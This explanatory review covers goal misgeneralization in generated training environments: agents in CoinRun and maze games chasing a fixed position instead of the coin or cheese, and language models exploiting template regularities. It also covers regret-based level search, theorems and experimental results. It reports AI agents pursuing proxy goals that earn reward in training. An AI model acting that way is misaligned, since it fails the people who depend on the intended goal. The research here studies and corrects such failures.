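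Agents trained on too few distinguishing levels did badly on this test. They still played ordinary levels well, and in the test they usually went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so a general lack of skill is not the main explanation. The results also qualify the hopeful reading of CoinRun, since a small share of distinguishing levels can leave the shortcut in place.

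### Why training can keep the shortcut

A short calculation by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains how this can happen. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Compare an agent that always pursues the proxy goal with a perfect one. On non-distinguishing levels the proxy agent loses nothing. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

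(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Real training does not reach the best possible average return, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy agent's policy is one of these.

Suppose a share β of the levels in deployment is distinguishing. By definition, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C on each of them, so its average loss in deployment is more than β × C.

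For example, if α = 0.001, β = 0.99 and C = 0.9, the proxy agent loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 in use. If a perfect agent would average 0.95 in both settings, the proxy agent averages at least 0.949 in training and less than 0.059 in use. Held-out levels would be little help in finding the fault, since 1,000 of them would include only about one distinguishing level.

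Under the theorem, training may end with the proxy agent, but it doesn't have to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which affect which of several policies with nearly equal scores is learned. CoinRun shows how much this matters. OpenAI's better network still failed about 2 percent of levels after training on an unlimited supply. If the agents of Langosco and colleagues were similarly imperfect, ignoring the randomly placed coins would have lowered their score no more than their ordinary mistakes did. They still learned to go for the coin, because training had not reached its limit on those levels and each missed coin moved the policy slightly towards collecting coins.

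A share above ε is not a guarantee of safety either. If the proxy agent loses an average of d on each distinguishing level, instead of the full 1, its training loss is only α × d. To put it outside the tolerance, the designer needs

α > ε / d.

With a tolerance of 0.02, a proxy that loses the whole reward on distinguishing levels exceeds the tolerance only if those levels make up more than 2 percent of the total. If it loses a fifth of the reward, they must make up more than 10 percent. At a discount of 0.999 per step, a 20-step detour reduces the reward by just under 2 percent, so an agent that makes this detour on every level stays within the tolerance even if all the levels are distinguishing.

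This may be what happened in the maze with a small cheese region. In training, an agent that heads for the corner and then looks for the cheese wastes only a few steps. When the cheese can be anywhere, an agent that does the same thing can miss out on the entire reward.

The argument also applies to parts of the level space. If an agent goes for the cheese everywhere except in a few unusual spots, its training loss is limited by how often the cheese is in those spots. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for such gaps by placing the cheese in each of 122 squares of one maze. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels succeeded in more of the squares, but some still had blind spots, which a good average on distinguishing levels can hide.

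### Why the thresholds differ

The reported percentages disagree partly because they measure different things. One team made large changes to a small share of the levels, while another changed most of them slightly. Even when a percentage is the share of levels with a randomly placed reward, not all of those levels are necessarily distinguishing levels. A better measure is how much reward a scripted proxy agent loses on the training distribution, which is α × d in the calculation above.

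Following the proxy also loses more reward in some games than in others. Going to an empty dish ends the episode without the cheese, whereas collecting too many keys mostly delays the next chest. This difference is consistent with the lower threshold for the dish. It explains the corner game less well, where an agent that waits in the corner also gets nothing, although it still has time to go back for the cheese.

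Some cues are also easier for a network to pick up than others, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this. Their network receives a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. The cheese had one grid, but the team gave the dish six identical ones to make it easier to pick up. When they reduced the six to one, domain randomization became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The generator was the same in both cases, so the right share of distinguishing levels depends on how the level is presented to the agent as well as on the level itself.

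What the agent can see may also explain why coins near the end were enough in CoinRun while cheese near the corner was not enough in the maze. CoinRun's image shows only the player's surroundings. A ledge with a coin looks much the same halfway through a level as near the end, so an agent that learns to collect the coin in one place will probably collect it in the other. The default maze agent sees the whole maze, including where the cheese is relative to the corner, so it can easily learn a rule that applies only near the corner. Nobody has tested this explanation, but training maze agents on a small window centred on the mouse would be one way to do so.

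Another cause is the number of distinguishing levels an agent meets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated their agents after each batch of 256 levels. When 0.1 percent of levels are distinguishing, about 77 percent of batches contain none, and most of the others contain just one. At 10 percent, a batch contains about 26. Over 200 million steps, an agent meets about 16 distinguishing levels at 0.001 percent, roughly 1,600 at 0.1 percent, and roughly 156,000 at 10 percent.

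Longer training should help, since it supplies more distinguishing levels and brings the policy closer to the best one. In the dish game it helped a little. Agents trained with a share of 0.1 percent gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, domain randomization still did much worse after 1.5 billion steps than methods that search for levels on which the agent does badly. But at 0.01 percent, 1.5 billion steps include only about 1,200 distinguishing levels, fewer than the 0.1 percent agents had met when they began to improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether each distinguishing level has less effect when such levels are rare, or whether the agents had not met enough of them.

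The networks and algorithms differed too, and Shah and colleagues kept only the best-scoring version of the agent from each training run. With so many differences, neither the 2 percent from CoinRun nor the 10 percent from the grid worlds can serve as a rule for other generators.

### What the repair costs

Randomizing a reward's position can change how many levels are solvable. The grid-world generators place a wall on each square with a probability of 25 percent and do not check for a path. About 18 percent of levels are unsolvable when the cheese is always in the corner, compared with about 7 percent when it is placed randomly. The corner is easier to block because it has only two neighbouring squares, and the chance that both are walls is 1 in 16. An interior square has four neighbours, and the chance that all are walls is 1 in 256. In a platform game, randomizing the position could easily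 make fewer levels solvable, because many spots are too high to reach.

Every policy gets a return of zero on an unsolvable level, so the agent learns nothing from it and the best possible average falls. In a grid maze, a shortest-path algorithm finds unsolvable levels quickly. Keys and chests levels are harder to check, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked 21,600 orders of collection per level to calculate the best return. For Procgen's platform games, a designer could write a search program that tries sequences of moves. The Procgen documentation describes functions for saving and restoring a game's state, which would let such a program try several jumps from the same point.

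Ninja's generator builds a guaranteed route of platforms and sometimes adds superfluous ones. A mushroom on the route is certain to be reachable, so no search is needed, but an agent heading for the end may well touch it by accident. A mushroom on an extra platform would better test whether the agent is looking for it, but someone has to check that the player can get there.

Moving the coin in a CoinRun level also changes the level's difficulty. If the coin is near the start, the player can reach it without passing most of the pits and saws. If it is on a high ledge, reaching it may require a jump that ordinary levels never require. A change in the average score could therefore reflect either the new difficulty or the agent's reliance on the coin's usual position. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often they missed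 the coin on levels where it was placed randomly.

Replacing the old levels completely can also create the opposite problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents only on levels with many keys and few chests, the agents did worse on the original levels, which have few keys and many chests. This did not happen in the two cheese games, where a random position can still be the old one or close to it, whereas the two kinds of keys-and-chests level do not overlap.

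Scores from the repaired generator cannot be compared with earlier ones, and Procgen's minimum score for CoinRun no longer applies because it comes from levels with the coin at the end. Offering the repaired generator as a separate option, with its own name and minimum score, would keep the two sets of results apart. Users could then choose either version, as they can with the option for the speed squares.

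Varying the fixed feature can also introduce new regularities. If the generator puts every coin within reach, an agent may learn to pursue any coin it sees, and then waste an episode below one it cannot get to. In the CoinRun version by Shah and colleagues, no coin hangs in mid-air. In the mixed version of keys and chests, every level has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent could learn a separate habit for each kind of level and have no sensible rule for a level with six of both.

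A mixture carries a further risk if the changed levels also differ visibly in some other way, such as their background. The agent could then learn to look for the coin only when it sees that background. Generating everything except the coin's position with the same code prevents this.

### Choosing a dose and checking the result

If the task does not require the feature, and its random positions include the old one, the simplest choice is to randomize it in every level. Randomizing it in only some levels makes sense when the designer wants the original levels to stay common, when checking solvability takes a lot of computation, or when the changed levels are much harder. The following procedure works for either choice.

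1. Write down the range of values the feature could take where the agent will be used, and make the generator cover all of it. Add a setting for the share of levels that get a non-default value, and remove or repair unsolvable levels.
2. Script an agent that pursues the proxy as well as possible, or train one by rewarding the proxy. Measure how much of the intended reward it loses on the new training distribution. If the loss is smaller than the usual difference between two training runs, raise the share or move the reward further.
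3. Train agents with several shares, such as 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent. Use at least three runs for each, with the network, the observations and the number of steps that users are likely to choose.
4. Test every agent on the same set of levels with moved rewards, and again with the reward invisible. Group the results by the reward's position to find blind spots. Test on ordinary levels too, and count deaths separately from misses.
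5. Find the share beyond which the results stop improving, and choose a larger one to leave a margin. Then repeat the test with a different network and with longer training, since both can move the threshold.
6. Audit the new generator as if it were someone else's. Tabulate the positions again, look for relations between the changed feature and everything else, and rerun the blind policies and the agent with a hidden reward. Publish the new minimum score under a new version name.

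Most of the compute goes to training. Testing six shares with three runs each takes 18 runs. At the 30 GPU-hours per run that Langosco and colleagues report, that is 540 GPU-hours, compared with 54 on Procgen's easy setting. The cheese games, which are grid worlds, take about 40 minutes a run, or 12 hours in total. A designer could use a small grid version to find faults in the procedure before running it on the real game, but would still have to determine the share on the real game.

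The procedure repairs only the features on the auditor's list. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty of this approach is anticipating every relevant kind of variation. One of their examples is an agent that followed a misleading partner. Its builders suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but a designer would think of this only after noticing that the partner had always been right during training. Shah and colleagues also proposed measuring what fraction of fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when varied. This would help designers estimate how many constants in their own generators are likely to need to be varied.

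## Letting training search for levels where the shortcut fails

The training program can search for harmful regularities, so no designer has to notice them first. It looks for levels where the agent earns much less than it could. An agent that runs past moved coins does this badly on most levels with a moved coin, so the program should pick out those levels without any instruction about coins.

Researchers call this approach *unsupervised environment design*. They measure the shortfall as *regret*, the gap between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets:

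regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, regret is low on easy levels, where the agent already does well, and on unsolvable ones, where no agent could do better. It is highest on levels that are hard for the agent but solvable.

Selecting the levels with the lowest return works badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in their game with cheese in the corner of a maze, and in most training runs about 80 percent of the selected levels were unsolvable. The agents failed even on ordinary levels.

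### How the search works

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, describe a method called robust prioritized level replay. The training program keeps a buffer of levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In a scoring round, the generator makes a batch of new levels. The agent plays them but does not learn from them. The program estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
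2. In a training round, the program draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. The agent plays them and learns from the results, and the program updates the estimates.

Once the agent masters a level, its regret on that level falls and another level replaces it in the buffer. The buffer therefore acts as an adversary, since its levels keep changing to target the agent's current weaknesses.

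An earlier version of the method also let the agent learn from the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a share p of training uses the highest-regret levels and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing strategy. The agent's worst-case regret can then exceed the lowest possible by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of returns. If returns run from 0 to 1, the excess is at most 0.2 when p is 0.9, but when p is 0.5 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Learning only from the buffer gave better results on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks, despite using less data.

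*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After a training round, the program makes a few random changes to the levels just played, such as adding or removing a wall. It scores the edited levels and keeps those with high regret. This relies on the assumption that small edits change regret only slightly, so most near-copies of a useful level are useful too.

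### Why low worst-case regret rules out the shortcut

Ordinary training aims for a high average return, and a proxy goal that fails only on rare levels barely lowers the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret, even approximately, avoids this problem.

In their main setting the agent sees the whole level. One policy could therefore, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level the generator can make. Its average regret over any mixture of those levels is then also at most ε:

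V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε,

where Λ_deploy is the distribution of levels the agent meets in use.

This result does not depend on how common distinguishing levels are in the original training distribution. The proxy agent in the previous section's example loses more than 0.9 on each distinguishing level, so training that gets within, say, 0.02 of the minimum worst-case regret cannot end with that agent. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best on every mixture of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most ε.

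The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels. In one version of the result, an adversary that falls short by δ weakens the bound to ε + δ. The theorem also allows harmless traces of the proxy, such as a detour that reduces the return by less than ε.

The guarantee can be much weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Suppose some levels hide the coin behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. An agent can only guess, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. A second agent might guess equally well but also lose half the reward when the coin is in plain view. Both agents have the same worst-case regret, so minimizing it doesn't favor the better one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined objective could address this.

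### Estimating the best possible return

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways to get this number. One is an exact solver written for the game. In the corner-cheese game, it finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return is 0.999 to the power d − 1. For a path of 20 steps, that is 0.981.

The other estimate can be used in any game. It takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the current policy's average return there. The result is too low if the agent has never done well on the level. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away but the agent always walks to the corner and stays there. Its true regret is 0.981, but its best and current returns are both zero, so the estimate is zero, the same as for an unsolvable level. The estimate becomes useful only once the agent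 has reached the cheese by accident.

Other estimates have similar weaknesses. *Positive value loss*, which Parker-Holder and colleagues used for ACCEL, averages the amounts by which an agent's results exceed its own predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. An agent that misses a moved coin does worse than it predicted, so training may pass over the levels that matter most here. PAIRED, an older method, trains a second agent and uses the amount by which it outscores the first as the estimate. If both agents learn the same proxy, the second won't outscore the first on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

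### Results in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired each search method with each estimate and tested all four combinations in the three games from the previous section. In the corner-cheese game, domain randomization needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing before it generalized correctly, while all four combinations did so with 1 percent. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

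The experiments' settings give a rough count of the distinguishing levels available to the search. Robust replay scores about 3.1 million new levels in a 200-million-step run. If 1 percent of them are distinguishing, that is about 31,000 levels, several times more than the 4,096 the buffer holds. If 0.001 percent are, there are only about 31. ACCEL generates new levels half as often, so at the lower share it would generate about 16 distinguishing levels, but it can make many near-copies of each. Its edits in these experiments could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so a copy of a level with moved cheese had the cheese in the same place as the level it was copied from.

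The regret-based methods were also less sensitive to how the level was presented. The extra grids for the dish had hampered domain randomization, but the adversary selected distinguishing levels at nearly the same rate with and without them, perhaps because it relies on returns and never uses the grids.

In another test in the corner-cheese game, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly on mazes with the cheese anywhere, whatever the size of the training region. The regret-based methods selected more of the distinguishing levels and in some cases learned to find the cheese throughout the maze.

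These gains require extra simulation. For every step the agent learns from, both search methods simulate about two more for scoring. Runs in the cheese games took twice as long, about 80 minutes. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, most of the regret-based methods did better with about 600 million simulated steps than domain randomization did with 1.5 billion, so the extra simulation does not by itself explain the results.

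The exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the estimate based on the best return so far. This is probably because distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely opens all the chests by chance and the program underestimates the best possible return.

Suppose an agent wastes time on keys and opens one chest every time it plays such a level. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its best return so far is 1, the same as its average, so the estimated regret is 0. On an ordinary level, the same agent opens three chests in half its attempts and two in the rest, so the estimate is 0.5. The program therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL then makes the problem worse by filling the buffer with near-copies of ordinary levels. Using the exact solver removed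 the problem, which supports this explanation.

Other research also suggests that the estimates are a weak point. In *No Regrets* (2024), a nearly exact measure of regret did well in a simulated navigation task when the program considered only solvable levels, but did badly without that restriction because it favoured unsolvable ones. *No Regrets* proposes selecting levels by *learnability*, which is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, noting that exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy.

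Learnability is usually p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. If an agent never collects a coin off its path, both p and learnability are zero. Training that uses learnability instead of regret therefore still needs occasional accidental successes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied how learnability relates to goal misgeneralization. Work on better regret estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

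### What the search needs from the generator and the reward

A search over levels can find only what the generator or the editing step can produce. The standard CoinRun generator never moves the coin, so replaying its highest-regret levels would not teach an agent to look for the coin. Jiang reports that an earlier form of prioritized level replay significantly reduced the generalization gap on 7 of the 16 Procgen games. The held-out levels came from the same generators, so this is evidence only that the agents memorized less.

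Better editing can make up for a limited generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL that, in the cheese games, moved the cheese to a new random position in every level it edited. It filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the generator made none. The designer had to let the editor move the cheese, but did not need to know that the cheese's position mattered. A designer could let the editor change every object's position, colour and number, then use the search to find which changes expose a weakness.

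The same applies to features outside the map. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which selects pairs of levels and co-players by regret. Shah and colleagues' agent followed a misleading partner because its partners in training had always been reliable. A search like MAESTRO's might have exposed this failure, but only if the pool had included a misleading partner.

The selected levels can also help with an audit. If the cheese is out of the corner in 1 percent of generated levels but 40 percent of levels in the buffer, the designer has found a feature the agent handles badly. Comparing the generated and buffered levels on every recorded feature could reveal regularities the designer missed.

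The reward also has to be correct on the unusual levels. Suppose the code for the coin reward only checks whether the player has reached the last column. This makes no difference on ordinary levels. On levels with a moved coin, an agent that runs to the end still gets the full reward, so its regret is zero and the search does not detect the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can use distinguishing levels once they have been identified, and that the reward on those levels is reliable.

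Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, propose having a language model analyse the agent's policy during training and suggest situations in which the agent might fail. The agent then plays in those situations, and its reward comes from a model trained on the language model's preferences. This could reduce the need for designers to foresee failures, but someone must still be able to build the suggested situations, and the language model has to judge correctly what the designer wanted.

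### Learning the goal from unrewarded levels

Sometimes a developer can observe the new levels but cannot score the agent on them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm for this situation, called ACE, in *CoinRun*. ACE belongs to a family of methods that look for several explanations of the same training data. Another of these methods, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data but are pushed to disagree on unlabelled data.

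ACE first received rewards on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each without any reward. From these images it formed two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen function as its reward. In a variant without the human choice, the agent maximized the average of the two functions.

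The table shows how often each agent took the coin on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The baseline picked at random among three rightward moves, so it was not fully random.

| Agent | Levels on which it took the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 levels, sampling error is only a few tenths of a percentage point, too small to explain the differences between these agents. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beat the baseline by 16.20 points, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline, which has not learned to avoid hazards. Using the same trained agents with invisible coins as the baseline would be better. ACE cut the failure rate from about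 41 to 28 percent, but the published figures do not separate deaths from missed coins.

Behavior in one level gives some direct evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal. The standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the title's claim of "solving" goal misgeneralization is too strong, because the ACE agent still fails more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it forms its candidate rewards, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment from the paper's description.

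ACE still needed levels on which the two goals differ, but it did not need a reward on those levels. A person supplied the missing information by choosing an image.

### Asking an expert, or describing the goal in words

An agent that meets distinguishing levels only after training could ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent call a helper and tested five rules for when to call, all based on how unsure the agent was about its next action. Each rule used a threshold set on ordinary levels. For example, the agent could ask for help whenever its confidence fell below the 20th percentile of its confidence on those levels.

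All five rules raised the agent's score by about the same amount on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better, probably because more of the requests came early in the level, when the helper could still guide the agent to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector trained to recognize unusual observations. It barely beat the uncertainty-based rules when given the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal activations, but only about as well as random requests.

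The helper had trained on levels with moved coins, so a developer able to produce it could use it in place of the original agent. The method makes more sense when the helper is a person, whose time is expensive. Trinh and colleagues left that cost out of the reward and compared scores at each frequency of asking for help. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), released a benchmark covering several environments, in which the agent has no contact with experts during training.

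Another approach is to describe the task to the agent in natural language. Giulio Starace did this in his 2023 master's thesis to encourage agents to learn the intended goal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite it as a complementary approach. The instruction "get the coin" identifies the coin as the goal even when the coin is always at the end of the level and the reward can't distinguish the two.

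But if every training level comes with the same instruction, the agent can ignore it like any other constant. Adding levels labelled "go to the end" would not help while the coin is still at the end, because both instructions call for the same actions. The agent has to learn elsewhere what the words mean, for example from tasks where it must choose between several objects, or from a language model trained on ordinary text. It must then apply that meaning in CoinRun, where running right has always been enough.

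## The same problem in templated tasks for language models

Language model developers have adopted generated tasks to prevent memorization, just as game researchers adopted generated levels. A program can write unlimited new questions, and if it can also check the answers, those checks can supply the reward. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

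### A template, a problem generator and a verifier

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 400 such programs and defines each as a triple (I, P, R). I is an input *template*, a fixed text with gaps. P is a *problem generator*, which draws random values to fill the gaps. R is a *verifier*, a program that checks the model's answer and issues the reward. A difficulty level d controls which values the generator tends to draw.

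In the sorting task, the template consists of an instruction to sort N numbers in ascending order, followed by the numbers. At a low difficulty, the generator might draw N = 4 and the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4. The model is not allowed to run code, so it writes out its working and then gives an answer. The verifier compares this answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program, so "2, 4, 7, 9" earns the reward. Once the model solves at least 90 percent of the problems at the highest current level, the generator adds longer lists.

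A verifier doesn't always need the solution. In the Sudoku task, the generator fills a grid correctly and blanks out some cells. The verifier only checks that every row, column and block of the model's answer follows the rules, so any valid grid earns the reward.

The random values correspond to what a seed changes in CoinRun, and the template corresponds to what the code keeps fixed. In the sorting task, the word "ascending" never changes. A model that follows this word therefore gets the same reward on every instance, including held-out ones, as a model that ignores it and always sorts in ascending order. Asking for descending order would show which model follows the instruction.

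### Whether fresh instances are enough

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 task generators in *Reasoning Gym* and argue that generation "eliminates memorization concerns by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical". Cobbe and colleagues had made much the same argument for game levels. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) cite Procgen as a forerunner of their generators for logic, planning and algebra.

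Whether instances are all different depends on the task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a generator for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight characters, but so few with two that the team could use only 200 for training, compared with 1,000 for the larger sizes.

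Even when every instance is new, the argument covers only what the generator varies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, express this limit in a formula. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut that predicts the reward throughout training. Let η be the share of new tasks on which the shortcut still works, and δ the least it loses on average on the others. The model's average loss is then at least

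(1 − η) × δ.

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1, whether the model trained on a thousand instances or a billion. Chen and colleagues assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the real method, and that training therefore favours it. The formula explains why more of the same data would not fix a model that relies on the shortcut, but it doesn't show how often models come to rely on it.

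Besides varying the numbers, the generators in Reasoning Gym have "stylistic" settings for variable names, number formats and the framing of a problem. Lacombe and colleagues still criticize Reasoning Gym and similar libraries for relying on puzzles, games and templates that yield limited diversity.

Generators of templated tasks for language models can have regularities too. One generator writes systems of linear equations and asks for the value of one unknown, or for a statement that the system has no solution or more than one. It starts with a system that has a unique solution, then adds a contradictory equation to leave no solution or removes an equation to leave more than one. If nothing else changes the count, a model can recognize both cases by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns, and would need algebra only when the solution is unique.

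### A model that solved logic puzzles without learning logic

The clearest demonstration of this problem in text comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the language model BERT on a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts about a person, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The model has to predict whether a further statement, such as "Alice is sad", follows.

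The puzzles are simple enough that a failure to solve them is hard to excuse. They use one fixed wording and 150 adjectives whose meanings don't matter. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Solving one takes at most six steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also showed that BERT is large enough for the task. They set the weights of one copy by hand so that it applied the rules step by step, and it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

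To train the model from examples, they needed a way to draw puzzles at random. Giving every possible puzzle the same chance doesn't work well, because more than 99.99 percent of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- *Rule-priority* sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then draws the facts and rules at random. The program works out afterwards which statements are true.
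- *Label-priority* sampling first decides which statements will be true and then draws facts and rules that agree with that decision.

Both methods can produce any puzzle in the family, but with different probabilities. The team drew 560,000 puzzles by each method, with equal numbers at each reasoning depth, and trained a separate model on each set. They also trained a model on a mixture and tested it on a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to give statements more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at four depths, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

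| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

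Each model looked almost perfect on held-out puzzles from the source it was trained on, but did little better than guessing on puzzles from another source. The rules of logic were the same in both, so the models must have learned something other than those rules.

In one respect this result is more troubling than CoinRun's, where training never included a level with a moved coin. Here, every test puzzle could have appeared in training, and the failure came from a change in how often each kind of puzzle appeared.

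### Clues that come with the task

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to *statistical features*, which are simple properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer, such as the number of rules. The statement is true in 49.9 percent of rule-priority puzzles with 38 rules, but in 92.7 percent of those with 80. A model can therefore often get the answer right by judging the length of the rule list.

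Another is the average number of conditions per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one condition:

branching factor = (facts + total conditions in all rules) / (facts + rules).

A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so a higher branching factor makes a true answer less likely.

Nobody put these clues into the generator deliberately. An extra rule can make more statements provable but can never make a proved statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more true answers unless a designer works against it. Zhang and colleagues found this correlation under both of their sampling methods and under uniform sampling. They conclude that such features are inherent in logical reasoning. The strength of the correlation differs between methods, however, which is why a model that relies on it fails when the method changes. The number of rules is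 therefore a generator regularity, but a designer can't remove it by changing one line of code, as they could with CoinRun's coin.

The team tried to remove it by discarding puzzles until true and false answers were equally common at each number of rules. If a share p of the answers in some group is true, balancing the group means keeping all the puzzles with the rarer answer and an equal number of the others. To end up with as many puzzles as before, the generator must produce

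k = 1 / (2 × min(p, 1 − p))

times as many. The next table shows how k grows when a designer has to balance several features together.

| Group of rule-priority puzzles | Share of true answers | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, branching factor near 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor near 2.7, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Balancing the number of rules alone took 5.6 million puzzles, even with a limit of 80 rules. A limit of 110 would have taken about 56 million. There could also be countless other features that nobody has thought of, so Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove them all.

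Balancing this one feature did help. At depth 6, a model trained on balanced rule-priority puzzles scored 68.1 percent on label-priority puzzles, compared with 57.3 percent for the model trained on unbalanced ones. The model trained on unbalanced puzzles fell from 95.5 percent on ordinary rule-priority puzzles to 88.3 percent on balanced ones. Reliance on the number of rules probably explains a good part of this 7.2-point fall, though Zhang and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that it is the only possible explanation. The balanced puzzles seem to be harder in general, since even the model trained on them scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary ones.

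The estimate also assumes that designers balance their puzzles by throwing some away. The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) instead takes a provable statement and corrupts one step of its proof. The true and false versions should then have about the same number of rules, though subtler clues could remain.

BERT is tiny by today's standards and had to answer without writing out any steps. The experiment shows how testing on held-out puzzles can fail to reveal a shortcut, but it provides little evidence about how often current models take one.

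### Changing the template under newer models

Researchers usually test for such shortcuts by altering a problem in ways that should not matter and measuring how far the score falls. Much of this work follows *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered them by up to 65 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were reproducing reasoning steps seen in training.

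A re-evaluation cast doubt on part of this evidence. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models on the variants with new names and numbers and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The templates also introduced a regularity by producing larger numbers than the original questions. After controlling for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

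The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse. A score of 80 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a small drop is easy to miss. All the models were old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so the largest drops in the original study are unaffected.

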